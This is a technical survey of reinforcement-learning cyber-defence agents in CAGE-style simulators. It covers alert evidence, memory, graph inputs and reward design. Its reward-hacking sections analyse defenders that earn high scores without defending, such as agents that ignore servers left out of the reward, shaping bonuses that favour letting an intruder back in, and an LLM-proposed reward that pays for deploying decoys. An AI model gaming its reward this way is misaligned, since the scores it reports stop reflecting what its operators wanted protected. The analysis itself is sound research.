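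False alerts can take up much of an agent's time. Each user action in CAGE 4 has a 1 per cent chance of raising one. If every user in a full zone of 16 machines acts at every step, the agent sees at least one false alert in about 15 per cent of steps. If it responded to each alert it saw with a five-step Restore, it would spend nearly half its time reinstalling clean machines. For the headquarters agent, with up to 48 machines, the share would be about three-quarters.

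### What one alert is worth

Suppose a detector checks hosts 10,000 times, and ten of those checks are of compromised hosts. It raises an alert in 90 per cent of the checks of compromised hosts and 1 per cent of the checks of clean ones. That gives nine real alerts and about 100 false ones (1 per cent of 9,990), so only about 8 per cent of its alerts are real. The share is this low, even though the detector is fairly good, because checks of clean hosts outnumber checks of compromised ones by 999 to one.

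The agent could check each flagged host a second time. We assume the two results are independent, so a mistake on the first check doesn't make a mistake on the second more likely.

| Results on the same host | Compromised | Clean | Share compromised |
|---|---|---|---|
| One alert | 9 | 99.9 | 8% |
| Alert, then alert | 8.1 | 1.0 | 89% |
| Alert, then no alert | 0.9 | 98.9 | 1% |

Each alert multiplies the odds of a compromise by 0.90 / 0.01, or 90. The odds start at 1 to 999, rise to about 1 to 11 after one alert and reach about 8 to 1 after two.

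At the second check, an agent without memory receives the same 1 whether the host raised an alert a moment ago or has been quiet for a week, so it has to treat a host that is 89 per cent likely to be compromised the same as one that is 8 per cent likely. If it restores every host that raises an alert, it carries out about 109 restores, of which 100 are useless. An agent that remembers the first alert and waits for another carries out about nine, of which one is useless. However, it misses about two of the ten compromises instead of one, and it gives the intruder the time between the checks. Waiting is worthwhile if the checks are a minute apart, but it may not be if they are ten minutes apart and the attack doubles every ten minutes.

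The jump to 89 per cent depends on alerts being independent, and real alerts often are not. For example, a backup program that looks suspicious tonight will look suspicious again tomorrow. If a clean host that has raised one false alarm has a 50 per cent chance of raising another, the second check produces 8.1 real alerts and 50 false ones, so only 14 per cent are real. If every false alarm repeats, the second check does not help.

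Missed detections can repeat too, because a detector that does not recognise an intruder's tools will miss them on every scan. CAGE 4 generates false alerts with a fixed probability each time a user acts, so a repeated alert is much stronger evidence of an intrusion in the simulator than on a network where a backup program repeatedly triggers false alerts. A policy trained in CAGE 4 will probably give repeated alerts too much weight.

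A host's location in the network, like its history, can raise the odds that it is compromised. If red already holds a neighbouring machine, the chance that the host is compromised might be 10 per cent before any alert, rather than 0.1 per cent. A single alert then raises it to 91 per cent. An agent that knows which machines are connected can therefore use location to get much of the information that another agent gets by waiting.

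### Carrying the past forward

The simplest way to give an agent memory is to input its last few observations together. Ten of CAGE 4's 92-entry observation vectors make an input of 920 numbers, most of them zeros or repeats. Adding a few summaries for each host to the current observation, such as the number of recent alerts and the time since the last one, keeps the input smaller. H-MARL, a CAGE 4 defender built from a hierarchy of policies, also adds indicators to the standard vector.

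In theory the complete summary of the past is a belief, which assigns a probability b(s) to every possible state s. After action a and observation o, the agent updates it by Bayes' rule:

b′(s′) ∝ O(o | s′, a) × Σₛ P(s′ | s, a) b(s)

The sum predicts how the network may have changed since the last step. The factor O then raises the probability of the states in which the observation was likely, and rescaling makes the probabilities add up to one. The alert example applies this calculation to a single host whose state does not change between checks.

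A belief satisfies the Markov property exactly, but it is far too large to compute. If each host is clean, accessible to red at user level or fully controlled by red, CAGE 2's 13 hosts have about 1.6 million possible states, and 112 hosts have about 10⁵³. A designer can keep one probability per host instead of one per state, but this ignores that compromises spread between neighbours. Updating the belief also requires P, which includes red's strategy, and a defender that assumes the wrong strategy will be confident in wrong beliefs. Recurrent neural networks don't need P to be specified. They pass a set of numbers from each step to the next and learn during training what to store in it, but people then have trouble checking what the agent remembers.

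Memory may help in CAGE 4. Dudman and Bull (2025), in *Towards a Generalisable Cyber Defence Agent for Real-World Computer Networks*, note that the best competition entries used hand-written rules or kept track of past observations and actions. This is weak evidence, because those entries also differed from the rest in other ways.

A more direct test comes from CAGE 3, the drone challenge. Each of 18 drones carries dormant malware. When the malware activates, it removes the blue agent from the drone and starts to attack the others. In *Canaries and Whistles*, Hicks, Mavroudis and colleagues (2023) first wrote a defender by hand. Every healthy drone broadcasts its identity number at each step. If a drone stops broadcasting, its neighbours treat it as compromised, warn the others, and block it or try to retake it. This defender scored −1,578 on average, on a scale from −9,000 to 0. Learning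 agents with the challenge's standard observation scored −7,618, not much better than the −8,292 for a team that does nothing.

The standard observation lacked information that the hand-written strategy needed. Its 109 entries included the drone's coordinates, its neighbours' coordinates and the latest alerts, but did not show which drones had been broadcasting a step earlier. Retaking a drone also takes several actions in order, and the agent could not see which of these it had already tried on each neighbour. The researchers replaced the observation with a 58-entry vector that left out the coordinates and added the last action taken on each neighbour and an estimate of whether that neighbour needed fixing. The score rose to −6,884.

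That closes about 12 per cent of the gap to the hand-written defender. The improved agent appears to have trained on a slightly different reward, but a version with the original reward scored −6,771, so the reward does not explain the gain. Communication might explain it, because the program worked out which neighbours needed fixing from the drones' broadcasts, so the new vector supplied the content of messages as well as a memory. When the researchers kept the old observation and let the agents broadcast their chosen actions, the score was −6,745, slightly better than with the redesigned vector. The paper seems to report only one trained policy per design, and a second training run might have come out differently. The results show clearly that the original observation lacked something the agents needed, but not how much of the improvement came from memory.

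### Inputs that do not depend on a fixed list of hosts

A policy that relies on each machine's fixed position in its input breaks when someone renumbers the machines, even if the policy has memory. *Automated Cyber Defense with Generalizable Graph-based Reinforcement Learning Agents* describes KEEP, a defender that avoids this problem by taking a graph as its input. The nodes are hosts, files, network connections and subnets, and edges join related nodes. A host node records the host's operating system, version and patches, and whether it is a server. A file node records details such as the file's path, its vendor and whether it has a valid signature. A connection node records whether the service behind it is a decoy, which the standard CAGE 4 vector omits.

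A graph neural network turns this into a description of each node. In each layer, every node v averages its own numbers with its neighbours' and passes the result through the same small calculation:

hᵥ′ = σ(W × mean(hᵤ for u = v and all neighbours of v) + b)

Here hᵥ is the list of numbers that describes v, the weights W and b are the same for every node, and σ is a simple nonlinear function. KEEP uses two layers, so each host's description draws on all nodes up to two edges away. An alert on one host can therefore change how the agent interprets an alert on its neighbour. KEEP also adds a summary of the whole graph, an average with learned weights, to account for more distant events.

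The actions follow the same pattern, with one set of weights scoring "restore", "remove" and the rest for each host. When a machine joins the network, the list of possible actions grows and the agent doesn't need retraining. Connections that blue has noticed apparently stay in the graph until a Restore clears them, which gives KEEP a partial memory as well.

The paper's CAGE 2 experiments included a version of KEEP that used the same graph layers but joined the host descriptions in a fixed order at the end. It scored −57.3 on the normal network, summed over the contest's six test settings. Renumbering every host lowered its score to −1,951, close to the −1,999 of an agent that acts at random, while the scores of the versions without a fixed order changed by less than 2 per cent. The protection against renumbering therefore came from treating every host with the same weights, not from the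 graph alone.

This flexibility slightly lowers performance on the unchanged network, where KEEP scored −60.1 and the contest's best entry scored −54.6. KEEP performed well when its designers added or removed a single host, but had difficulty when they added eight user machines at once. In the CAGE 4 contest, it came fifth overall and first among the entries that did not rely on hand-written rules.

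KEEP's most striking scores come from an abstract simulator called Yawning Titan. After training on one random network of 40 nodes, KEEP scored 0.996 out of 1 on new networks of that size, while an agent using the simulator's standard observation vector scored 0.17. But one of the two features the agent observes for each node is whether an attacker has compromised it, so the result is weak evidence of how KEEP would perform if it had to infer compromises from alerts.

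Dudman and Bull's system, TERLA, uses only the information in the standard CAGE 4 vector, which it rebuilds as a graph with different kinds of node. Each host has two features, its process alert and its connection alert. Two graph layers process the nodes, and a final step adds up the results over all hosts, so the policy receives 70 numbers whatever the size of the network. The policy then chooses among five general actions, such as "re-image the most compromised host", and a fixed rule picks the target. Hosts with both kinds of alert come first, then those with a process alert, then those with a connection alert.

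Summing over hosts makes the input compact but makes it harder to tell which host raised which alert. A single alert adds 1 to a sum whatever the zone's size, but adds only 1/16 to an average over a full zone and 1/48 at headquarters. But sums grow with the network, and KEEP avoids them because they can mislead a policy on networks much larger than the one it trained on.

Over 100 episodes in CAGE 4, five separately trained TERLA agents averaged −2,773, and five agents with the plain vector and an ordinary neural network averaged −2,825. With standard deviations above 900, this is not a real difference. A single TERLA policy copied to all five positions did better, averaging −2,048, and could learn from what happened in every zone. The plain design does not allow a shared policy because headquarters has a longer vector. TERLA agents acted in only 6 to 7 per cent of steps, compared with about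 a third for the plain agents.

Dudman and Bull changed the reward and the set of actions along with the input, so the scores do not show how much the graph contributed. When they gave the plain agents the new reward and made them wait for each action to finish, the agents averaged −6,300, barely better than doing nothing. Those two changes therefore do not explain TERLA's performance. Nobody tested the plain vector with the five general actions, which may account for much of that performance.

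When several hosts have the same alerts, TERLA acts on the first one in the list because, as Dudman and Bull explain, nothing in the CAGE 4 observation would help it choose. That is true of a single observation, but a record of past alerts would often distinguish the 89 per cent case from the 8 per cent case.

### Reading the logs themselves

KEEP and TERLA both need raw events to have been turned into neat facts about hosts. *NetForge RL* (Jankowski, 2026) presents a simulator that tries to do without this step. Three blue agents each guard a zone of a generated network, and the simulator records logins, new processes and other events in the format of real Windows logs. An encoder breaks each record into short runs of characters, gives more weight to the rarer ones, and compresses the result into 128 numbers. Each agent receives the average of these numbers over the eight latest records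 from its zone.

Because the encoder works on characters, it can accept logs in any format, including ones its designer has never seen. The agent also has to reason from the kind of evidence a real defender gets. But averaging the records removes their order, so a scan followed by an exploit looks the same as an exploit followed by a scan. An incriminating record in a window of eight also contributes only an eighth of the average, and eight more events push it out. Harmless activity constantly adds new records, and an attacker could presumably speed this up with a few ordinary logins.

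The rest of NetForge RL's observation is mostly unused because its size is fixed. The simulator reserves 100 slots for hosts but uses only 15 to 30 of them. The table of which host can reach which therefore has 10,000 entries, of which at most 900 concern pairs of hosts that exist. This table makes up about 94 per cent of everything a blue agent receives.

Writing and encoding the logs takes time too. The full simulator runs about 144 steps per second on a laptop. The CAGE 3 learners trained for 25 million steps, which would take a single copy of the simulator two days. Jankowski offers a faster version that reaches 250,000 steps per second when it simulates thousands of networks at once. But this version replaces the logs with a single alert level for each host, and a policy trained on it cannot be used in the full simulator.

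Nobody has yet shown that an agent can learn from the full log input. Jankowski's one training result, a rise in average reward from 0.13 to 0.71, comes from the fast version. Tests of the full simulator used a scripted defender that reacts to alerts. It scored close to 1 when the signs of an intrusion were clear, 0.79 when the alerts arrived late, and 0.50 when one true alert appeared among decoys of equal severity. The simulated background traffic also comes from simple templates, and Jankowski acknowledges that an encoder can partly recognise it by its vocabulary, so an agent could learn to spot the templates instead of the attacks.

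### More to learn from, and more to falsify

The alert example supports giving an agent more information, since a second source of evidence turned a weak suspicion into near certainty. Hicks and colleagues identify two drawbacks. An irrelevant feature that varies a lot makes learning harder, because the agent has to learn by trial and error that it means nothing. It also gives the attacker one more thing to manipulate.

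The evidence on whether smaller observations help agents learn is mixed. In the drone study, Hicks and colleagues cut the input almost by half and got a better score, but giving the agents messages, which more than tripled the input, helped at least as much. The number of entries seems to matter less than whether they are relevant to the agent's decisions. Leaving fields out can also have drawbacks. TERLA's designers left out the firewall and policy entries and removed the actions that open and close the firewall, so its agents cannot seal off a zone when an attack spreads quickly.

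An attacker can mislead an agent without altering the data it observes. Molina-Markham, Miniter and colleagues (2021) argue that research on fooling learned agents often assumes an adversary who can edit the agent's inputs directly. In a network, that would mean tampering with traffic and logs, which encryption and other ordinary measures can prevent. They consider it more realistic that the attacker will behave in ways that produce misleading records. This seems right for logs in transit or in a central store, but it is less convincing for a host where the intruder already has root access and can write false records before anything encrypts them.

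KEEP's designers found a simple case in which attackers' behaviour misled a defender without any records being falsified. The winning defender in CAGE 2 has two policies, one for each of the contest's attackers, and uses its observations to identify which attacker it is facing. When the designers made both attackers pause at random, about half the time, the defender mistook the slower version of one attacker for the other and applied the wrong policy. In the worst case, its score deteriorated by 1,982 per cent.

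An attacker can similarly abuse a rule that requires two alerts. In CAGE 4, red's fast scan takes one step and raises an alert three times in four. If red scans a healthy server twice, it has a 56 per cent chance of raising two alerts in a row. An agent that has learned to restore after two alerts will then take the server out of service for five steps, although red spent only two. The calculation that gave 89 per cent is valid only if false alarms are accidental, and here red causes them on purpose.

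Designers can make the agents harder to deceive by choosing features that an attacker can't easily control. An intruder chooses the names and paths of its own files, so KEEP's file features are easy to manipulate, but a valid signature from a known vendor is harder to fake. Alerts from two separate sensors, such as one on the host and one on a network device, are more independent than two alerts from the same sensor, and the attacker has to deceive both. Designers can also train the team with and without a doubtful feature and test both versions against a red agent that tries to exploit it. If the feature improves the score only against attackers who ignore it, it will probably do more harm than good on a real network.

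## Writing the reward

Comparing a team's scores with and without a feature is useful only if the score reflects what the organisation wants from its defence. The score is a sum of rewards, and someone has to choose the value of each one.

### Several goals and one number

Security specialists usually describe what they protect as confidentiality, integrity and availability. *Alignment of Autonomous Cyber Defense Agents via Adaptive Policy Shaping* (Mujtaba, Ravichandran and colleagues, 2026) defines the corresponding losses as unauthorised access to sensitive data, unauthorised changes to data, and disruption of services for legitimate users. A defending agent's own responses can also cause losses by disrupting services.

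Reinforcement learning needs a single reward number at each step, so the designer has to decide how many minutes of outage are as bad as one stolen customer record. There is no agreed figure, and a hospital would presumably choose a different one from an arms manufacturer. In *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Automated Resilient Cyber Defence*, O'Driscoll, Hagen and colleagues (2024) object that a weighted sum of the different harms fixes the trade-off before training, and that the agent's users cannot change it later.

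Confidentiality is especially hard to capture with a per-step penalty. If blue receives a penalty for each step that red is on a server, the penalty stops when blue restores the server, even though red still has any data it stole.

The worst losses are rare, and an average can hide them. Suppose policy A loses 7 points in every episode. Policy B loses 1 point in 999 episodes out of 1,000 and 5,001 points in the other, when an intruder destroys the company's backups. B loses 6 points on average, so training for the highest expected return favours B, although many organisations would choose A. A training run of a few thousand episodes would also contain only a handful of these disasters, giving the agent little to learn from.

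A successful defence often produces no event to count. In *Autonomous Network Defence using Reinforcement Learning*, Foley and Highnam (2022) tested their winning entry for the first CAGE challenge against an attacker that only sleeps. It always got the perfect score of 0, but so would a defender that never acted. *Reward Shaping for Happier Autonomous Cyber Security Agents* (2023) notes that rewards in this field are sparse and concentrate on unwanted events such as breaches, not on good habits such as regular scanning.

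### The prices in CAGE 2

The CAGE 2 reward formula contains only four prices.

| Event | Reward | Behaviour it encourages |
|---|---|---|
| Red has root on a user machine or a minor operational machine | −0.1 per step | Tolerate the intruder unless it threatens a server |
| Red has root on a server | −1 per step | Restore the server at once |
| Red uses Impact on the operational server | −10 each time | Guard the route to this machine before anything else |
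| Blue uses Restore on any machine | −1 | Restore servers readily and user machines rarely |

The reward therefore penalises one server under red's control as much as ten user machines, and one Impact as much as ten Restores. Restoring a laptop carries the same penalty as restoring the operational server, although only the server's outage would stop the factory. Hicks and colleagues use these two machines to illustrate how a reward can unintentionally treat very different situations as equal.

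Blue receives no penalty while red has only ordinary user rights on a machine. It also receives no penalty when a user's work fails, so the penalty for using Restore is the only part of the reward that represents the users' interests.

A rule separate from the reward stops blue from ever clearing red's first machine. Foley and Highnam explain that this prevents trivial solutions. Without the rule, blue could presumably win by restoring that machine at the start.

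### What one price decides

Suppose red controls a server with probability 0.08, which is about the value of a single alert in the earlier example. A compromise costs 1 point per step and 20 steps remain. If blue leaves the server alone, its expected loss is

0.08 × 1 × 20 = 1.6

The penalty the designer sets for Restore can determine whether blue should restore a server. With the same server, alert and intruder, blue should restore the server if the penalty is 1 point and leave it alone if the penalty is 2.

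In general, with probability p, a loss of c points per step, n steps left and a price C for Restore, blue should restore when

p > C / (c × n)

The threshold for the server is 5 per cent if the penalty for restoring is 1 point and 10 per cent if it is 2. A user machine loses only 0.1 points per step, so its thresholds are 50 and 100 per cent. At the higher penalty, blue gains nothing by restoring a user machine with 20 steps left, even if it is certain that red is there. Multiplying every reward by ten would not change these thresholds, because the best policy depends only on the ratios between rewards.

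This calculation assumes that red does not spread, that Restore works immediately and that blue has to decide now. If blue can wait one step for a second, independent check by the same detector, waiting is better whether the penalty for Restore is 1 point or 2. The expected loss is then about 0.3 points with the smaller penalty and 0.4 with the larger. After a second alert, the probability that the server is compromised is 89 per cent, and blue should restore it with either penalty. The size of the penalty therefore matters most when blue cannot get more evidence in time.

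### The prices in CAGE 4

CAGE 4 penalises blue mainly for harm to users, and the penalties change with the mission. Each cell below lists three penalties in order: the points blue loses when a user's local work fails, when a user cannot reach a service, and when red uses Impact or a user connects to a compromised service. All five blue agents share the total.

| Zone | Phase 1 | Phase 2A | Phase 2B |
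|---|---|---|---|
| Headquarters | 1, 1, 3 | 1, 1, 3 | 1, 1, 3 |
| Contractor network | 0, 5, 5 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Restricted zone A | 1, 3, 1 | 2, 1, 3 | 1, 3, 3 |
| Operational zone A | 1, 1, 1 | 10, 0, 10 | 1, 1, 1 |
| Restricted zone B | 1, 3, 1 | 1, 1, 1 | 2, 1, 3 |
| Operational zone B | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 | 10, 0, 10 |
| Internet | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

Restore takes a machine out of service for five steps, and blue loses points each time the machine's user tries to work locally during that period. If the user tries at every step, blue loses 5 points in phase 1 and 50 in an operational zone during its mission, as much as for five Impacts. The actual loss is lower because users do other things as well, but the best plan is still to clean an operational zone before its mission starts. Once the mission is under way, blue may do better to tolerate an intruder that it would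 have removed earlier.

The penalty for failed connections discourages blue from closing firewalls. In phase 1, blue can lose 5 points for each failed connection involving the contractor network, so it has a strong reason to keep open the route that red will use to get in. In later phases the contractor row drops to zero, and the penalty for closing that route becomes much smaller. Failed connections also carry no penalty in an operational zone during its mission, when the communication policy cuts the zone off anyway, so blue can seal the zone without losing points.

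The third penalty encourages the headquarters agent to prioritise stopping intruders over serving users, since an Impact there carries three times the penalty of a failed task. In the idle operational zones, the two penalties are equal.

None of these penalties applies while red merely holds a machine. Blue loses no reward if an intruder copies files and leaves, as long as the intruder never uses Impact and no user connects to a service it has compromised. The documented reward therefore hardly measures confidentiality.

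The two deployed networks also have different penalties, for no obvious reason. Network A's restricted zone has penalties of 1, 3 and 3 when the network is idle in phase 2B, while network B's has penalties of 1, 1 and 1 when it is idle in phase 2A. A team trained on these penalties has more reason to protect idle network A than idle network B.

TTCP's published tables are missing a penalty for Restore that Rice and colleagues found in the code. Researchers also do not always use every phase. For example, Wang and Dechene trained only on phase 1, so their agents never encountered a penalty of 10.

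### High scores from poor defence

Reward hacking is when an agent collects a lot of reward without doing what the designer wanted. The simplest cause of a misleadingly good score is a reward that leaves something out, as Mujtaba and colleagues demonstrated in a modified CAGE 2. They added an authentication server, a database server and a front-end server, and excluded all three from the reward. A defender trained with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard learning algorithm, scored −588 per episode, compared with −3,199 for a defender that only monitored the network. On a separate measure of damage to the three servers, where 0 is best, both scored 0.61. The researchers set up the experiment to expose this gap, but the author of a real reward may leave out a server by accident.

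O'Driscoll and colleagues found the opposite failure in a policy they trained only to keep services open to users. It gave users the most access of any policy they tested, but red reached the operational server and used Impact.

Constant restoring is only a hypothetical failure in CAGE 2, because each Restore carries a 1-point penalty. An agent that restored at every step would lose 100 points in 100 steps, while Foley and Highnam's agent lost about 8 against the harder of the two active attackers in the first challenge, which had the same penalties. But suppose a designer worried about rare disasters raised the penalty for Impact from 10 to 10,000. Restoring the operational server at every step would then break even if each Restore prevented a 1 in 10,000 chance of an Impact.

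In another hypothetical case, a designer copies CAGE 4's zero penalty for failed connections into the reward for a network where people in the operational zone need outside services. The agent would then lose no reward by cutting them off at the first alert.

A reward function can also encourage an agent to do nothing. Hicks and colleagues give a typical example, in which an agent receives −2 when a host is compromised, −1 for a Restore and +0.1 for not intervening. An agent that stays idle for 100 steps earns 10 points, enough to offset the penalty for five compromised hosts if it applies once per host.

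Hicks and colleagues recommend simple, sparse rewards because each extra term adds an invented trade-off. With a sparse reward, however, the agent may have to try many actions before it receives any useful signal. *Beyond Rewards in Reinforcement Learning for Cyber Defence* (2026) examines the choice between sparse and dense rewards.

### Hints that leave the best policy unchanged

Designers often try to speed up learning by adding extra rewards to guide the agent, which is known as reward shaping. A careless addition can change which policy is best. Suppose a designer adds 3 points whenever blue cleans a server in CAGE 2. Blue loses 1 point for an intrusion that lasts one step and another for using Restore, so it gains 1 point each time it cleans the server, and its best policy is to let red back in.

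Potential-based shaping avoids this problem. The designer chooses a potential Φ(s), a number that says how good each state seems, and adds the following to the reward for moving from state s to state s′:

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here γ is the same discount factor as in the return. If the potential is 0 when the server is clean and −3 when red controls it, and γ is 0.99, blue receives −2.97 when red takes the server and +3 when blue cleans it one step later. Discounting reduces the +3 to 2.97, so the two rewards cancel exactly.

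The same cancellation happens over a whole episode. After T steps, the discounted sum of the hints is

γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

The potentials in between cancel, because each one is added at one step and subtracted at the next. If the designer sets the potential of the final state to zero, only −Φ(s₀) is left. This term depends only on the starting state, so it changes every policy's return by the same amount and the best policy stays the best. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains that a non-zero final potential would bias the total. An agent might then work to make the network look good at the last step.

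Ng and colleagues proved the general result in 1999. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that single steps in a cycle can still bring positive hints. In the example, blue receives +0.03 for each step that it leaves red on the server, but no policy can raise its total by going round the cycle. Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, that among hints that depend only on the transition, no other form is guaranteed to preserve the best policy in every task.

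*Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) notes that shaping is guaranteed not to change which policy is best, even if the potential is wrong. A bad potential can still slow training. The same guarantee means that shaping cannot repair a bad reward. If the original reward favours leaving the red agent on a user machine, the shaped reward does too.

### When the state is hidden

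In a simulator, the designer can calculate the potential from the true state without showing that state to the agent. The ranking of policies still doesn't change, because every policy's expected return shifts by the same amount. On a live network nobody knows the true state, so a designer who wants to continue training there has to base the potential on what blue has observed.

In principle, a shaping potential can depend on more than the current state. *Subgoal-based Reward Shaping to Improve Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) extends the guarantee that shaping leaves the best policy unchanged to potentials that depend on the history of visited states. *Optimal policies for Bayesian olfactory search in turbulent flows* (2022), a study of following a smell to its source, defines the potential on the agent's belief about the hidden state. In practice the full belief is too large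 to compute, so the designer is likely to settle for a rough threat score based on alerts, which rises with every false alarm and stays low while a quiet intruder is at work. Shaping with such a score still leaves the best policy unchanged, but it may make that policy harder to find.

*Ask the Expert* (Martinez, Satyam and colleagues, 2026) tested a potential of this kind, based on how severe the compromises seemed and how important the hosts were. Agents trained for 300,000 steps on the first two CAGE challenges. Of the two attackers, one heads straight for the operational server and the other explores the network. The table shows final scores. For the potential-based hints, it gives the best score from three hint strengths. The last column shows scores with a bonus based on a language model's advice.

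| Challenge and attacker | No shaping | Potential-based | Language-model bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAGE 1, direct | −25.9 | −34.4 | −22.3 |
| CAGE 1, exploring | −27.7 | −18.0 | −9.7 |
| CAGE 2, direct | −21.5 | −24.7 | −17.9 |
| CAGE 2, exploring | −30.4 | −34.2 | −28.6 |

Potential-based shaping did worse than no shaping in three of the four settings. Its guarantee concerns the best possible policy, which the agents evidently had not found after 300,000 steps. A different potential, such as one calculated from the simulator's true state, might still do better.

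### Keeping the objectives apart

A designer can train several policies, each with a different weighting of the objectives, and let the organisation choose among them instead of fixing the weighting in advance. The useful candidates form the Pareto front, the set of policies that cannot be improved on one objective without getting worse on another.

O'Driscoll and colleagues tried this on an enlarged CAGE 2 network with nine user machines, six enterprise servers and episodes of 512 steps. Their security objective was the usual CAGE 2 reward, and their user objective was the number of ports a green agent could reach on a randomly chosen machine. They trained eleven policies, shifting the weight from one objective to the other in steps of 0.1. The results for three of these policies follow, as far as the averages in the paper's appendix can be matched to the weights.

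| Weight on security | Weight on users | Security score | User access |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 | −687 | 2,360 |
| 0.4 | 0.6 | −1,159 | 4,817 |
| 0 | 1.0 | −4,577 | 5,498 |

Moving from the first policy to the middle one doubles users' access and increases the security loss by about 70 per cent. Moving from the middle policy to the last adds only 14 per cent more access but roughly quadruples the security loss. A manager can discuss these trade-offs much more easily than whether the weight should be 0.4 or 0.5.

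However, Blue can raise the measure of users' access by starting extra services, because each one opens another port that counts towards the total. Some of the improvement may therefore come from ports that no user needed. The security score is still a weighted sum, with the old weights for laptops, servers and Restores, so only the trade-off between that sum and users' access is open to discussion.

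Training a policy for each weighting took about four hours. Two objectives weighted in steps of 0.1 give eleven weightings, but four objectives give 286, which would take about 48 days to train on the same machine. O'Driscoll and colleagues also tried a single network that takes the desired result for each objective as an input. It took 48 hours to train and usually behaved the same whatever result they asked for. They suspect that it could not distinguish good actions from lucky outcomes, since both the attacker and the users behaved randomly.

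Keeping objectives separate may help even when their relative weights are fixed. In another experiment, the researchers scored red's access to machines separately from the disruption caused by Impact and Restore, and weighted the two equally. The goal was the same as with the ordinary sum, but training was about 30 per cent faster and the final reward about 17 per cent higher. They suggest that one objective may have been much easier to learn than the other.

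### Adjusting the policy after training

Mujtaba and colleagues leave the trained policy alone and change how the agent chooses its actions afterwards. They combine the trained policy with a hand-specified one that favours actions protecting a chosen property:

π(a | o) = (1 − α) π_RL(a | o) + α π_align(a | o)

The agent follows its training when α is 0 and only the added policy, π_align, when α is 1. An operator can change α during an incident without retraining. In the adaptive version, a rule sets α to 1 whenever the agent observes that red has hit one of the three extra servers, and to 0 otherwise.

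They compared this with adding a bonus, weighted by λ, to the reward during training. Each result below is an average over five trained agents, for the 16-host network with confidentiality as the chosen property.

| Defender | Steps with a favoured action | CAGE 2 reward | Damage to the three servers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring only | 0% | −3,199 | 0.61 |
| Trained policy alone | 0% | −588 | 0.61 |
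| Mixed, α = 0.5 | 53% | −991 | 0.29 |
| Added policy alone, α = 1 | 100% | −3,648 | 0.27 |
| Adaptive | 52% | −970 | 0.28 |
| Bonus in training, λ = 1.5 | 53% | −658 | 0.28 |
| Bonus in training, λ = 3 | 90% | −723 | 0.27 |

Every method roughly halved the damage, but the agent that followed only the added policy lost more of the ordinary reward than a defender that took no defensive action. The agent trained with the bonus protected the servers equally well and lost the least ordinary reward. The percentage of favoured actions is a poor guide to the outcome, because the agents with 52 and 100 per cent suffered almost the same damage.

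Mujtaba and colleagues prefer adjustment after training because the bonus stopped working on larger networks, but their figures only partly support this. On a network of 46 hosts, when availability was the chosen property, agents trained with the larger bonus took a favoured action in only 6 per cent of steps and suffered damage of 0.48, compared with 0.08 for the adaptive agent. But the adaptive agent's ordinary reward fell to −11,206, below the −8,343 of the defender that only monitored. When confidentiality was the chosen property on the same network, the two methods were nearly level on both measures.

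The adaptive agent also reacts late, because it changes its behaviour only after red has hit a server. People still have to choose its numbers. The damage measure gives confidentiality a weight of 0.6 and the other two properties 0.2 each, and π_align depends on a score for every possible action. The method's main advantage is that people can revise its priorities in minutes, whereas changing a trained-in bonus requires a new training run.

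### Asking a language model for the numbers

A designer who does not know how heavily to penalise the use of decoys could ask a language model. Mukherjee, Chatterjee and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Large Language Model-Based Reward Design for Deep Reinforcement Learning-Driven Autonomous Cyber Defense*, using a simulated network of 15 hosts in Cyberwheel. The blue agent could deploy a decoy, remove one or do nothing. They gave Claude Sonnet 4 a description of the simulator and the existing expert-written reward values, and asked how to make the blue agent more proactive. After its first answer, they asked for a version in which decoys still carried a penalty.

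They also asked it for reward values that would represent an aggressive attacker and a stealthy one. The last three columns show how many steps passed before red's first Impact in at least 95 per cent of episodes, so higher is better for the defender.

| Blue's prices | Do nothing | Deploy decoy | Remove decoy | Baseline red | Stealthy red | Aggressive red |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 0 | −20 | −1 | 15 | 13 | 10 |
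| Model, first version | −5 | +20 | −10 | 11 | 13 | 12 |
| Model, second version | −5 | −5 | −10 | 11 | 18 | 15 |

The model's first answer changed a 20-point penalty for deploying a decoy into a 20-point reward, with a further 2 points at later steps. Blue could then gain reward by deploying decoys whether or not they stopped anyone. Against the baseline attacker, it deployed far more decoys than the agent with expert-set values, but red reached its first Impact sooner. This looks like a case of an agent being rewarded for activity instead of results.

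Mukherjee and colleagues conclude that a defender should use the expert's reward values against the baseline attacker and switch to the model's second version against the "stealthy" and "aggressive" attackers. The experiment does not really support this advice. Red followed the same script throughout, and the researchers say its behaviour did not change significantly. The two labels refer only to the values that blue's reward assigns to red's actions, so blue cannot tell from red's behaviour when to switch. With 50 test episodes per combination, each figure also depends on the two or three worst episodes. The results do show that changing the reward values can change the policy a great deal.

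Martinez and colleagues give the language model a smaller role and need it only during training. Every ten rounds, their system shows Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite selected moments when an intrusion had just spread to a new host, and asks which host to analyse, restore or remove the attacker from. When the agent later chooses a recommended action in such a moment, it receives a bonus of at most 0.01. The bonus is not potential-based, and they do not claim that it preserves the best policy, but its small size limits the damage that bad advice can do.

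This bonus gave the best final score in all four settings of the test, but the comparison with potential-based shaping may not have been fair. The system identifies newly compromised hosts from a breakdown of the reward, which CybORG calculates from red's true access. It may therefore have used information that the alert-based potential lacked. The system also rewards Restore by default on any host the model does not mention, so some of the benefit may come from that fixed rule.

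In both studies the language model supplies general knowledge about security. The prompt has to include what an hour's outage costs a particular organisation, and Mukherjee and colleagues' published prompts contain no information of this kind. The organisation would have to work out that figure first, which is the hardest part of deciding what to reward.

### Learning the prices from people's choices

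People often find it easier to compare two outcomes than to put a number on either. A designer can show them pairs of recorded episodes, ask which they prefer, and fit a reward function R to the answers. A common model for the probability that someone prefers episode A to episode B is

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(R(B) − R(A)))

where R(A) is the total reward that the fitted function gives to episode A. Training adjusts the function until it predicts the choices well, and the agent then learns from the fitted reward.

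The Restore example shows how an operator's choices can be used to estimate the penalty for interrupting a service. Suppose an experienced operator would restore the server with an 8 per cent chance of being compromised when 20 steps remain. If each step of compromise counts as 1 point, the operator's implied penalty for the interruption is less than 1.6 points. If the same operator would leave the server alone when only five steps remain, the penalty is more than 0.4 points. Asking the operator more questions would narrow the range.

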